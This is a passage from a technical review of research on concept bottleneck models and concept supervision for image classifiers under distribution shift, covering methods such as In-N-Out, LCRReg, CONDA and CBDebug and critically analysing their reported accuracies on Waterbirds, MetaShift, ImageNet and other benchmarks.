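The choice of training images had a larger effect than the labels. The network with ordered labels found 53.6% of keypoints on cars cut off by the image edge when trained only on renderings of fully visible cars, compared with 78.5% when the renderings included cut-off and partly hidden cars.

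### Auxiliary information as an input or a target

The same extra information can have opposite effects depending on how a model uses it. *In-N-Out* (Xie, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers problems where labels are scarce but auxiliary information, z, is available for every input, x. For a satellite image, z might be the local climate. A model can take z as an additional input, or it can be pre-trained to predict z from x and then trained on the label, so that it doesn't need z at test time. Pre-training to predict z resembles concept supervision without a bottleneck, although much of the auxiliary information in the paper's experiments is not human-named concepts.

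Their theory uses a linear model in which

w = Bx, y = θ_w·w + θ_u·u + ε, z = Aw + Cu.

The input x has d components, but only the k features in w affect the label y or the auxiliary information z. The variable u stands for influences that x does not reveal, and ε is noise. Because z depends on u, a model that takes z as an input can partly recover u and predict y better. Xie and colleagues prove that using z as an input reduces the error on unshifted data when u affects the label and there are enough training examples.

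The extra input can increase error under shift. In their counterexample, x is a single number, z₁ = x + u₁, z₂ = u₂ and y = x + u₁ + ε. z₂ is irrelevant to y, but a model trained on finite data gives it a small weight by chance. If u₂ varies much more at test time than in training, that weight produces large errors, while a model that uses only x is unaffected.

Pre-training on z avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues prove that, for every test distribution of x and u that meets their conditions, the expected error after pre-training is no higher than that of a model trained on x and y alone. The main assumptions are:

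- The true relations and all the models are linear, and the matrices A, B and C have full rank.
- There are at least as many auxiliary values as features in w and as components of u.
- x and u are independent, each has an invertible covariance matrix, and u averages zero in both distributions.
- There are at least d + m labelled examples, where m is the number of components of u, and unlimited examples of x paired with z.

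Under these assumptions, pre-training finds the k features exactly. The remaining model estimates only k weights, so it cannot put any weight on the irrelevant directions of x. Suppose one such direction has a standard deviation of 0.1 in training, the combined variance of ε and the effect of u is 1, and there are 100 labelled examples. A model trained on x and y alone estimates a weight for this direction with a standard error of about 1. If the value in that direction is 3 at test time, the error in this weight adds about 9 to the model's expected squared error, which the pre-trained model avoids.

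The theorem covers more shifts than Koh and colleagues' result on data efficiency, but it too concerns errors caused by limited data. Requiring an invertible covariance matrix rules out a spurious feature that exactly duplicates a reliable one in training, which is the hardest case for a model trained on labels alone. The equations also assume a form of completeness, since z has to reveal every feature of x that affects the label. The proof keeps the pre-trained features fixed, so the label predictor receives only k values, which also form a bottleneck, though an unnamed one.

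Xie and colleagues tested the two uses of z on three problems. The first was to classify celebrity photographs as male or female, with seven attributes such as beards and makeup as z. The training photographs showed people without hats, and the shifted test set showed people with hats. The second was to recognise cropland in satellite images, with location and vegetation measurements as z. The training images came from Iowa, Missouri and Illinois, and the shifted test images came from Indiana and Kentucky. The third was to classify land cover into six types from satellite measurements over time, with climate data as z. The training data came from places outside Africa, and the shifted test data came from Africa.

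| Use of z | Faces, no hats | Faces, hats | Cropland, same states | Cropland, new states | Land cover, outside Africa | Land cover, Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 72.6% | 94.5% | 90.3% | 75.9% | 58.3% |
| Input | 92.4% | 77.4% | 95.3% | 84.2% | 76.6% | 54.8% |
| Pre-training target | 94.0% | 77.7% | 95.1% | 91.6% | 72.5% | 61.0% |
| Both (In-N-Out) | 93.4% | 79.4% | 95.5% | 91.9% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

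Using z as an input reduced accuracy under shift on both satellite problems, by 6.1 and 3.5 points. On cropland, location caused the drop. With only the vegetation measurements as extra inputs, accuracy in the new states was 1.5 points higher than without z. Using z as a pre-training target improved accuracy under shift on all three problems, though on land cover it lowered accuracy outside Africa by 3.4 points.

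In-N-Out, in the last row, combines the two uses. It trains a model with z as an input and uses that model to label extra images from the training distribution. It then fine-tunes the pre-trained network on these labels and the true ones. The final network does not take z as an input, but it still benefits from z because z makes the added labels more accurate on the training distribution.

The face experiment is the closest to concept supervision, because its auxiliary values are attributes that people can name. Using the attributes as inputs worked about as well under shift as using them as targets. The model that took them as inputs was not a concept bottleneck, because it used each photograph's recorded attributes rather than predicted ones.

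Pre-training in these experiments also had the advantage of using shifted images together with their auxiliary values. On land cover, Xie and colleagues repeated the pre-training with a quarter as many examples and varied where these came from. Accuracy in Africa was 57.7% with examples only from outside Africa, 59.3% with examples only from Africa and 59.8% with both, compared with 58.3% without pre-training. The theorem does not require shifted examples, since in a linear model the features in w are the same everywhere. In practice, much of the gain seems to have come from seeing the new kind of input. Climate data exist for the whole world, so shifted examples are easy to get. With human-named concepts, someone would have to label images from the new setting.

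### Penalising features that stray from a concept

Labelling a concept throughout a training set is expensive, especially in medicine. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra et al., 2025) proposes LCRReg, a method that needs only a few images with the concept marked. In the main experiment, the task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and the concept was the microaneurysm, a small swelling in a blood vessel that is an early sign of the disease.

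They cut marked lesions out of annotated scans and pasted them onto healthy retinas. For comparison, they pasted healthy tissue from the same positions onto the same retinas, so that the two kinds of image differed mainly in the lesions. A linear classifier trained to separate the network's responses to 128 such pairs gives a direction in feature space that represents the concept. During training on the main task, LCRReg adds the penalty

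1 − cos(a, Πa),

where a is the network's activation at a chosen layer and Πa is its projection onto the space spanned by the concept directions. With a single concept, an activation at 60° to the concept direction has a penalty of 0.5, and one that lies along it has none. A heavy penalty therefore narrows what the layer can represent, much as a bottleneck would, although the network has no concept output.

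On a toy dataset, the task was to detect squares, which always had diagonal stripes in training and never at test time. LCRReg was more accurate than ordinary training on this task and on versions with several shapes or classes. In the retinal experiment, the researchers added artificial markers that indicated the diagnosis in training and reversed them at test time. They compared LCRReg with ordinary training, multitask learning, a linear concept classifier attached to an intermediate layer, and PCBM-h, the post-hoc bottleneck with a second predictor that bypasses the concepts.

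The result depended on how the researchers chose the settings. When they tuned them on validation images with the same markers as the training set, LCRReg barely improved robustness, because the tuning favoured models that used the markers. Only PCBM-h remained robust, and it failed when every training image had a marker. They then used the settings that had worked on the toy data, including a penalty weight of 100. They report that LCRReg then outperformed all the other methods, but they give no accuracy figure for multitask learning, so the size of its lead over this ordinary use of concept labels is unknown.

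They also tried LCRReg on four other networks, with markers on all the training images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and diseased eyes, so guessing scores 50%.

| Network | Reversed markers, ordinary training | Reversed markers, LCRReg | No markers, ordinary training | No markers, LCRReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 14.8% | 31.5% | 75.3% | 80.1% |
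| ResNet152 | 14.6% | 16.8% | 84.8% | 82.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 43.7% | 65.7% | 88.9% | 85.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 18.0% | 49.1% | 79.7% | 66.3% |

LCRReg reduced the networks' reliance on the markers, but only DenseNet121 did better than guessing when the markers were reversed. The largest network, ResNet152, hardly changed. InceptionV3 gained 31 points with reversed markers but lost 13 without markers. None of the improvements was statistically significant for any individual network.

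Without artificial markers, the gains were small. Corbetta and colleagues trained models on one collection of retinal images and tested them on five others. Average balanced accuracy was 57.2% for ordinary training, 58.3% for LCRReg, 59.8% for PCBM-h and 61.2% for PCBM-h with LCRReg. All four models scored between 94% and 97% on the original collection, so concept regularisation prevented very little of the drop. PCBM-h's lead over LCRReg is weak evidence for bottlenecks. In the marker experiments, its concept part alone did no better than guessing, so most of its accuracy there must have come from the predictor that bypasses the concepts.

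### Concept regions and ordinary object masks

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) uses concepts to guide which parts of an image a classifier relies on. The method starts with a classifier already trained on ImageNet, usually a vision transformer. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, suggests visible attributes for each class, such as "long beak" for a bird, and a segmentation model marks where they appear in each image. The method keeps attributes that the segmentation model finds in at least 15% of a class's images, then merges the marked regions into a single mask S.

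Fine-tuning adjusts the classifier's relevance map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction. If Φ_p is the relevance of position p, scaled between 0 and 1, the two alignment losses are

L_concept = −average of log Φ_p over positions inside S,

L_non-concept = −average of log(1 − Φ_p) over positions outside S.

The loss outside the mask has a weight of 1.2, and the loss inside it has a weight of 0.5. A third loss reinforces the class the model already predicts, to stop its accuracy from collapsing. Fine-tuning uses only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes.

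The masks contain no concept names. Merging them discards the difference between a beak and a wing, and the classifier never has to predict either. No person labels the concepts, so this is not concept supervision in the strict sense. The masks can also include an object's surroundings, because the researchers regard water as useful evidence for a duck. On Waterbirds, including the surroundings would preserve the spurious feature.

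The five shifted benchmarks are ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that standard models misclassify; ObjectNet, with unusual backgrounds, angles and poses; ImageNet-R, with art and cartoons; ImageNet-Sketch; and SI-Score, which varies an object's location, rotation and size. In the main comparison, Elisha and colleagues report that the ViT-B transformer's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 27.8% on ImageNet-A, from 33.3% to 54.3% on ObjectNet and from 30.3% to 48.5% on ImageNet-R.

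Their other experiments with the same model show smaller gains, such as 7 points on ObjectNet instead of 21. The smaller figures are probably more reliable because they agree with a separate test, in which the average gain on ObjectNet across four models was 6.1 points for classes used in fine-tuning and 6.5 points for other classes. The benefit was therefore not limited to the classes used in fine-tuning.

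To test whether concept masks do more than hide the background, the researchers replaced them with whole-object masks and kept the losses the same. The table shows ViT-B's accuracy.

| Test images | Before fine-tuning | Object masks | Concept masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation (no shift) | 81.5% | 80.3% | 82.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 16.1% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| ObjectNet | 35.1% | 41.7% | 42.3% |
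| ImageNet-R | 33.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5% | 36.0% | 36.3% |
| SI-Score, location | 33.4% | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| SI-Score, rotation | 39.2% | 46.3% | 46.8% |
| SI-Score, size | 55.7% | 61.4% | 61.9% |

Object masks alone produced between two thirds and 93% of the gain on every shifted test. Concept masks added 1.9 points on ImageNet-A and less than 1 point on the other shifted tests. Results for a second transformer, DINOv2, were similar. Elisha and colleagues conclude that concepts are a significantly stronger signal than object masks, but the largest difference in the table, 2.3 points, is on images without shift. Concept masks may just reduce the classifier's general accuracy less than object masks do.

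Removing one loss at a time also suggests that the background matters. Accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 24.1% to 19.1% without the loss outside the mask, but stayed at 24.1% without the loss inside it. On art and sketches, where backgrounds are usually plain, the loss inside the mask mattered more, and removing it lowered accuracy by 2.0 and 1.1 points respectively. A stricter test of the role of concepts would use masks that cover arbitrary parts of each object and have the same total area as the concept masks.

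### Labels or architecture

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou credit the bottleneck layer itself for their models' robustness to misleading backgrounds. Their comparison on coloured backgrounds cannot establish this, because it did not include a multitask model trained on the same concept labels without a bottleneck. Li and colleagues' results show that such labels can help without a bottleneck. On the KITTI photographs, accuracy improved when the labels were added at the last layer, with extra outputs as the only change to the architecture. On PASCAL VOC, the labels helped with fully visible cars only when they supervised earlier layers, so the benefit also depends on which features the concept loss can change.

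None of these experiments shows whether concept labels can stop a network from using a strong shortcut. Li and colleagues did not include a strong shortcut in their renderings, and Xie and colleagues' theorem rules out a perfect one. Corbetta and colleagues did include one, but their penalty restricts the features as well as adding information about a concept. The concept-guided transformers learned mostly from masks that an ordinary object detector could have supplied. KnoBo's comparison is still the closest to a direct test, and in it the labels did better on X-rays and the bottleneck did better on skin lesions.

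## Waterbirds and MetaShift: concepts read from vision-language models

Comparing a concept bottleneck built on a frozen vision-language model such as CLIP with a linear probe on the same features shows what the concepts add. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's bottleneck outperformed the probe at classifying cats and dogs, using a concept list that left out the surroundings. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) compared bottlenecks with probes on five datasets, using concept lists that included surroundings, and the bottlenecks did much worse.

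### Three ways for a bottleneck to fail

Choi and colleagues sort shifts by their effect on the concept scores. A low-level shift, such as noise or blur, leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged. A concept-level shift, such as moving water birds onto land, changes that distribution but should not change the distribution of predicted labels. A bottleneck can then fail in three ways:

- The concept detector is not robust to a low-level shift, so noise or blur changes scores that should have stayed the same.
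- The label predictor is not robust to a concept-level shift. The scores correctly indicate land in the picture, but the predictor treats land as evidence against a water bird.
- The concept set is incomplete, so no label predictor could work on both the training and the test inputs.

The formal definitions are looser than the idea behind them. If a low-level shift is defined as one that leaves the model's scores unchanged, noise that changes them doesn't count, so the definition has to refer to the scores a perfect detector would give. Completeness requires only that some classifier's predictions have the same distribution on both sets of inputs, and a classifier that always answers "land bird" meets that requirement. Matching distributions also don't guarantee accuracy. If half the birds in a dataset were water birds, a classifier that used only the background would label half of them "water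 bird" both before and after the backgrounds were swapped, but it would go from always right to always wrong. To be useful, the definition should require a single rule from concepts to labels to be correct on both sets.

### Three bottlenecks against a linear probe

Choi and colleagues tested three designs. The post-hoc bottleneck follows *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022). It finds each concept's direction by training a linear classifier to separate images that show the concept from images that don't. The label-free bottleneck uses concepts that GPT-3 suggested for the classes. The third design learns whatever directions give the most accurate classification, so its concepts have no names.

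The shifted images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 covered 15 kinds of corruption at the second of five severity levels. In the Waterbirds training images, the type of bird always matched the background, and the test images reversed that match. The MetaShift training images showed cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test images showed both animals with shelves. For Camelyon17, the models classified slides of lymph-node tissue as benign or cancerous. They trained on slides from three hospitals and were tested on slides from a new one.

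The table gives accuracy averaged over the classes. Zero-shot classification matches each image directly against the class names.

| Test images | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Post-hoc | Label-free | Learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 91.2% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 66.7% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 62.7% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 68.4% | 83.9% |
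| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 51.9% | 55.3% | 51.5% | 52.2% | 72.3% |
| Waterbirds, training pattern | 82.6% | 97.4% | 97.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Waterbirds, reversed | 61.1% | 54.1% | 32.0% | 46.2% | 45.0% |
| MetaShift, training pattern | 95.7% | 97.3% | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| MetaShift, shelves | 94.7% | 80.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 90.5% |
| Camelyon17, same hospitals | 77.7% | 92.1% | 89.1% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
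| Camelyon17, new hospital | 84.6% | 93.7% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 95.0% |

Under shift, the two bottlenecks with named concepts beat the probe only on MetaShift, by 3 to 4 points, while the one with unnamed concepts beat it on four of the five datasets. If bottlenecks were robust because their concepts are meaningful to people, the two with named concepts should have beaten the probe on more datasets than the one with unnamed concepts.

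Only part of the unnamed concepts' advantage is robustness. These bottlenecks are all linear in the frozen features, so a well-fitted probe could match any of them. The learned bottleneck led the probe by 17 points on clean CIFAR-100 images, which suggests that the probe was badly fitted or heavily penalised. The lead was the same on corrupted images, so the bottleneck added accuracy but no robustness. On Camelyon17 its lead shrank from 5 points to 1 under the shift. MetaShift is the clearest exception, because the two models were level before the shift and 10 points apart after it.

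Camelyon17 was a weak test. With BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP pre-trained on many kinds of medical image, the probe was slightly more accurate at the new hospital than at the old ones, so a bottleneck had little loss of accuracy to prevent. With MedCLIP, which specialises in chest X-rays, accuracy fell between the old hospitals and the new one from 79.9% to 68.4% for the probe, from 76.9% to 67.4% for the post-hoc bottleneck and from 79.2% to 66.3% for the label-free one. Switching between the two networks changed the probe's accuracy at the new hospital by 25 points, far more than adding named concepts did.

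### Concept lists full of scenery

All three bottlenecks scored below the 50% expected from guessing on the reversed Waterbirds images. The post-hoc one did worst because its concept list covered nature, colours and textures, but not birds. Land-related concepts had the largest weights for "land bird", and water-related concepts for "water bird". Training did not discourage this, because the background alone was enough to classify every training image. The concepts described the spurious feature itself, as "harbor" and "lake" did in the experiment by Bénard and colleagues.

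The probe could use the background too, but it also had all the features of the bird, most of which the bottleneck discarded. A bad concept list can therefore be worse than no concepts. The post-hoc bottleneck still got 32% right rather than none, so its scores for scenery and texture must have contained some information about the birds.

The MetaShift list had the same flaw, because it included household objects, which were the main evidence for "cat". This probably did less harm because both animals appeared with shelves at test time, so the surroundings no longer helped identify the animal but didn't favor the wrong one.

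Zero-shot classification lost only 1 point on MetaShift. It uses no training images from the dataset, so it could not learn from them that cats go with beds. On Waterbirds it lost 21 points, so CLIP must have learned to associate water with water birds in pre-training. The class name "waterbird" may have made this worse, since it contains the word "water".

### Adapting to unlabelled test images

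Choi and colleagues responded with CONDA, a method that adjusts a bottleneck after deployment. It needs test images and some stored statistics about the training data, but no test labels or access to the training images. It first assigns each test image a provisional label, using whichever of the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe is more confident. It then processes the test images in batches, with one step for each kind of failure.

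Concept-score alignment repairs the detector. CONDA has stored the average and spread of each class's concept scores in the training data. It now moves the concept directions so that the test images' scores resemble those of their guessed classes, by minimising the average of

log(D_own / D_other) + λ‖C − C_train‖².

Here D_own is the squared distance between an image's scores and the average for its guessed class, and D_other is the mean squared distance to the averages of the other classes, both measured relative to the spread within each class. C contains the concept directions, and the term with λ keeps them near their original values in C_train. If D_own is 4 and D_other is 16, the logarithm is −1.4, and halving D_own lowers it to −2.1.

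The next step retrains the label predictor on the guessed labels to address a misleading rule. The last step adds a few new concept directions, with their own linear predictor, to make up for missing concepts. A penalty discourages the new directions from duplicating the existing ones.

Aligning the scores mattered most for corrupted images and for Camelyon17, where hospitals differ in staining and lighting. Retraining the label predictor and adding concepts mattered most on Waterbirds and MetaShift. On Waterbirds, score alignment alone reduced accuracy on the worse of the two classes to almost zero unless λ was large enough to keep the directions nearly fixed.

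With all three steps, the bottlenecks reached 60.7% to 62.7% on Waterbirds and 93.7% to 93.9% on MetaShift. These accuracies are close to those of the zero-shot classifier, which supplied many of the guesses and which the bottlenecks in effect learned to copy. Adaptation made a bottleneck worse where it was already better than the models supplying the guesses. The bottleneck with learned concepts fell from 89.8% to 85.1% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and from 95.0% to 92.5% on Camelyon17. When the researchers added heavy noise to the MetaShift test images, zero-shot accuracy was only 70.5%, and the first two steps cut the post-hoc bottleneck's accuracy from 89.0% to 67.6%.

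Choi and colleagues also tried the true labels in place of the guesses, as an upper limit on what adaptation could achieve. The post-hoc bottleneck then scored 95.4% on Waterbirds, but it was tested on the same images whose labels it had just learned. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images it reached 97.3%, compared with 66.0% on clean images without adaptation, so these figures mostly measure how well it can memorise labels.

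Adaptation also doesn't necessarily stop a model from using the background. After adaptation on Waterbirds, land-related concepts made the model more likely to predict "water bird". This fits the test images, where the backgrounds are reversed, but it is no better as a rule for identifying birds, and the model would presumably struggle if the original backgrounds returned. The added concepts are more encouraging, as an automatic naming method matched three of the five to feathers, wings and beaks. However, they raised average accuracy on MetaShift only from 94.0% to 94.6%.

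### Deleting a concept by hand

Someone who can read a model's concept list may be able to repair the model without test images by deleting the concepts that should not matter. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on ten MetaShift tasks. In each, the context of one class changed between training and test. For example, every training photograph of a table also contained a dog, but no test photograph of a table did. The bottleneck used visual concepts, including objects, settings and textures, with features from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

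They set the weight of the spurious concept to zero for the affected class. In a second version, they also scaled up the remaining positive weights so that the class's total positive weight stayed the same. For example, if "dog" had a weight of 2 and two other concepts each had a weight of 1, removing "dog" would double the other two weights. The table also includes PCBM-h, which can bypass the concepts.

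| Edit | Post-hoc bottleneck | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% |
| Spurious concept removed | 68.6% | 67.2% |
| Spurious concept removed, other weights rescaled | 75.0% | 71.3% |
| Fine-tuned on labelled test-domain images | 85.9% | 86.1% |

Before editing, PCBM-h was as accurate as the bottleneck even though it had access to all the features. So the bottleneck by itself seems to have added no robustness, and the benefit came from editing it. About two thirds of that benefit came from rescaling. Since rescaling adds no information about tables, it probably helped by correcting the balance between the affected class and the others.

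This experiment assumed that someone already knew which concept was spurious. In a second, 30 machine-learning practitioners and researchers saw only the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and chose which to delete. They did this for nine tasks, without knowing the shortcut or seeing how their edits affected accuracy. They removed 3.65 concepts per task on average, in about 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9%. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered it to 60.4%, while using test labels to choose deletions raised it to 74.0%. People were evidently good at recognising concepts that did not belong, and each of the 30 improved the model on average.

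Bénard and colleagues repeated the MetaShift edits with less success. Across six shifts, removing the spurious concept reduced a linear bottleneck's average accuracy from 85.0% to 78.1%. This average includes the model that stopped recognising beds once it lost "cat". The difference may come from the number of concepts, since they limited their model to about ten per class, whereas post-hoc bottlenecks often use many more. If a class has only a few concepts with positive weights, deleting the one with the largest weight can lower the class's score so much that the model never predicts it.

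Their own design, the Hoeffding bottleneck, was less fragile. It replaces the linear layer with a sum of curves, one for each concept:

score = constant + h₁(c₁) + h₂(c₂) + …

The model learns these curves from boosted decision trees and keeps the concepts whose curves vary most. The curves often resemble steps, since a concept score may matter only once it passes a threshold.

A small example shows why a linear layer might use an irrelevant concept where the curves would not. Suppose a class's score depends only on concept 1, and is zero when c₁ is below 0.5 and 10(c₁ − 0.5) above that. An irrelevant concept 2 happens to equal 1 − 2c₁ when c₁ is below 0.5 and zero above that. A straight line in c₁ cannot fit the bend, but 10c₁ − 5 + 5c₂ fits the score exactly. At c₁ = 0.2, c₂ is 0.6 and the sum is 2 − 5 + 3 = 0. A linear layer therefore gives concept 2 a large weight and will make errors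 if the two concepts stop being related in this way. In a simulation with a little noise, a linear model explained 80% of the variance with concept 1 alone and 94% with both. The Hoeffding method explained 99% and left the curve for concept 2 almost flat.

On the six MetaShift shifts, removing the spurious concept reduced the Hoeffding bottleneck's average accuracy only from 84.8% to 83.1%. With "cat" removed, it still recognised 82% of beds, compared with 87% before.

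The curves did not solve the problem on Waterbirds. The model that relied on "harbor" and "lake" was a Hoeffding bottleneck. It recognised more water birds on land than the linear version, which recognised only 22.1%, but both did worse than random guessing. When the Hoeffding bottleneck's background concepts were deleted without retraining, it classified most birds as land birds. It then recognised 97.7% of land birds on water, but only 36.1% of water birds on water and 11.7% of water birds on land. The deleted concepts had supplied much of the evidence for water birds, and the remaining weights had not been adjusted to compensate. The more balanced results given earlier for bird concepts alone came only after retraining.

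### Retraining after removal

Ordinary retraining can bring a deleted shortcut back through other concepts. The CBDebug method, from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, therefore uses the deleted concepts to make the training set less biased.

A person first marks the concepts that should not matter, such as "beach" and "forest". CBDebug records their scores for every training image, which gives a rough description of each background without anyone labelling it. It then looks for images whose combination of background and bird is unusual. To do this, it makes a copy of the data with the class labels shuffled, so that backgrounds and birds are unrelated, and trains a classifier to distinguish shuffled from real pairs. If the classifier gives an image a probability η of coming from the shuffled data, the image's weight in retraining is

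u = η / (1 − η).

Pairs that are rarer in the real data get higher weights. With η = 0.9, for example, an image counts nine times.

The next table shows the average weights on Waterbirds, using concepts chosen by one person. Unlike Choi and colleagues' version of the dataset, this one includes some training images that are exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background. The last column gives the weights that would make bird and background unrelated, calculated from the numbers of images.

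| Training images | Number | Average weight | Weight for exact balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Land birds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Water birds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Water birds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weights only partly remove the correlation between bird and background, possibly because concept scores measure the background imperfectly. After reweighting, about 61% of water birds appear on water, down from 95%, compared with about 12% of land birds. Reweighting also requires some training images that break the correlation. Choi and colleagues' training set had none, so no choice of weights could have separated bird from background.

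CBDebug therefore also alters some images, mostly those with low weights. It might blend a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a water bird on water without changing the label. Finally, it retrains the model on the weighted and altered images.

Six computer science graduate students marked concepts for PIP-Net and for a post-hoc bottleneck built on CLIP. PIP-Net learns its concepts as unnamed, recurring image patches, so the students judged them from examples. The Waterbirds task was the usual one, and the MetaShift task was to distinguish cats from dogs, with indoor or outdoor scenes as the spurious feature. The table gives worst-group accuracy, where each group is a combination of class and background.

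| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Reweighting only | 74.2% | 56.1% | 55.6% | 87.3% |
| Altered images only | 75.5% | 55.6% | 25.9% | 86.3% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

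Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and hurt the post-hoc bottleneck. This fits the idea that deletion hurts models with few concepts, since PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts and the post-hoc model only 10 to 30. CBDebug improved on the original model in all four cases. Its results for the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions, so the small lead of reweighting alone in that column is weak evidence that it works better.

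After CBDebug, the post-hoc bottleneck's five most important concepts for "water bird" all described birds, including "duck-like body" and "orange wings". Yet its worst-group accuracy was still close to chance. CBDebug retrained only the linear layer of this model, so it could not remove any influence of the background on the scores for bird concepts. PIP-Net's accuracy was higher, perhaps partly because CBDebug retrained its whole network, including the part that detects concepts.

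GPT-3.5 could partly replace the students in judging which concepts were spurious. With its judgments, the post-hoc bottleneck's worst-group accuracy reached 58.3% on Waterbirds and 87.5% on MetaShift. On CelebA, where the task was to distinguish blond from dark hair and the spurious feature was sex, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. On a set of skin lesion images with distractions such as rulers and ink marks, the AUROC rose from 0.39 to 0.58, only slightly better than guessing.

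CBDebug had higher worst-group accuracy than two methods that try to reduce bias without human feedback. Just Train Twice trains a model, then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong in a second round of training. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and emphasises the examples that the biased model performs poorly on. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 71.7% for Just Train Twice, 75.4% for Learning from Failure and 79.4% for CBDebug. On MetaShift, the figures were 51.9%, 56.0% and 57.3%, in the same order.

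However, both methods were applied to PIP-Net, not to an ordinary end-to-end network. The comparison suggests that human feedback is a better guide to the shortcut than a model's own mistakes, but it does not show that a corrected bottleneck is more robust than a corrected end-to-end model. CBDebug's weights depend only on the class labels and the scores of the deleted concepts, so they could also be used to train a linear probe or an end-to-end network. If that worked equally well, the concepts would still have been useful for finding the shortcut, but the final predictions would not need to be based on them.

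## Noise, blur and other image corruptions

Noise or blur in a photograph does not change the bird's species or wing colour. These corruptions can therefore increase only the concept error ‖g(x) − c‖ in the error bound given earlier, so they test the concept detector alone.

The argument for bottlenecks gives little reason to expect an advantage on corrupted images. It relies on concepts being less correlated than labels with a spurious feature, but noise that never appeared in training is correlated with neither. This fits the earlier results, in which Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's standard bottlenecks did no better than an end-to-end model, and Choi and colleagues' bottlenecks with named concepts did slightly worse than a linear probe.

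### Three bottlenecks on one encoder

Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, ran a larger comparison on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on the bird photographs of CUB. All their models used the same frozen CLIP encoder and differed in where the concepts came from:

- The label-free bottleneck used 4,589 text concepts for ImageNet and 329 for CUB.
- The post-hoc bottleneck used the same 4,589 concepts on ImageNet. On CUB, it learned its concept directions from the labels for Koh and colleagues' 112 attributes.
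- DCBM has no concept names to begin with. It cuts training images into segments, groups similar segments into clusters, and uses one segment from each cluster as a concept (2,048 for ImageNet and 1,024 for CUB).

Only the post-hoc bottleneck on CUB therefore learned its concepts from human annotation.

Four of the ten corruptions were standard: motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog. The other six imitated faulty sensors and dirty lenses, with dead pixels, missing scan lines or blocked patches. Each corruption had five levels of severity. The models trained only on clean images. The table gives accuracy on clean images and average accuracy over the ten corruptions at severity 3.

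| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CUB, clean | CUB, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 50.7% | 55.4% | 41.0% |
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |
| Label-free | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |

On ImageNet, the bottlenecks lost 22 to 25 percentage points and the probe lost 23, so the concepts made little difference to robustness. On CUB, the probe lost 22 points, while the post-hoc bottleneck lost 27, the label-free one 35 and DCBM 41. The probe was the most accurate model in every column.

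The post-hoc bottleneck, which used human-labelled concepts on CUB, lost the least of the three models there. On ImageNet, where it used the same text concepts as the label-free bottleneck, the two lost the same amount. Human annotation may therefore have helped, but on CUB the two models also differ in the number of concepts and in how they find the concept directions. Averaged by type, Zhang and colleagues' results put the post-hoc bottleneck ahead of the label-free one by about 4 points on the four standard corruptions and about 16 on the six sensor faults.

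Some of the sensor faults can hide the feature being detected, so they don't test the detector alone. A blocked patch covers 10% of the picture at severity 3 and 30% at severity 5, which can be enough to hide a whole wing. The bird still has a black wing, but no detector could be sure of that from the image.

### How noise reaches the label

Zhang and colleagues passed each image through the models twice, once clean and once corrupted, and compared the results at each stage. The figures below are averages over the ten corruptions at severity 5.

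1. CLIP turns the image into an embedding. The cosine similarity between the clean and corrupted embeddings averaged 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CUB, so the embedding kept much of its direction.
2. The concept layer turns the embedding into concept scores and standardises them, subtracting each concept's average on clean images and dividing by its spread there. The ranking of the standardised scores changed a great deal. The top concept was different for 82% to 91% of ImageNet images and for 89% to 100% of CUB images, depending on the model.
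3. The label predictor applies the weights it learned from clean images to these reordered scores. Accuracy fell to between 27% and 35% on ImageNet and between 16% and 29% on CUB.

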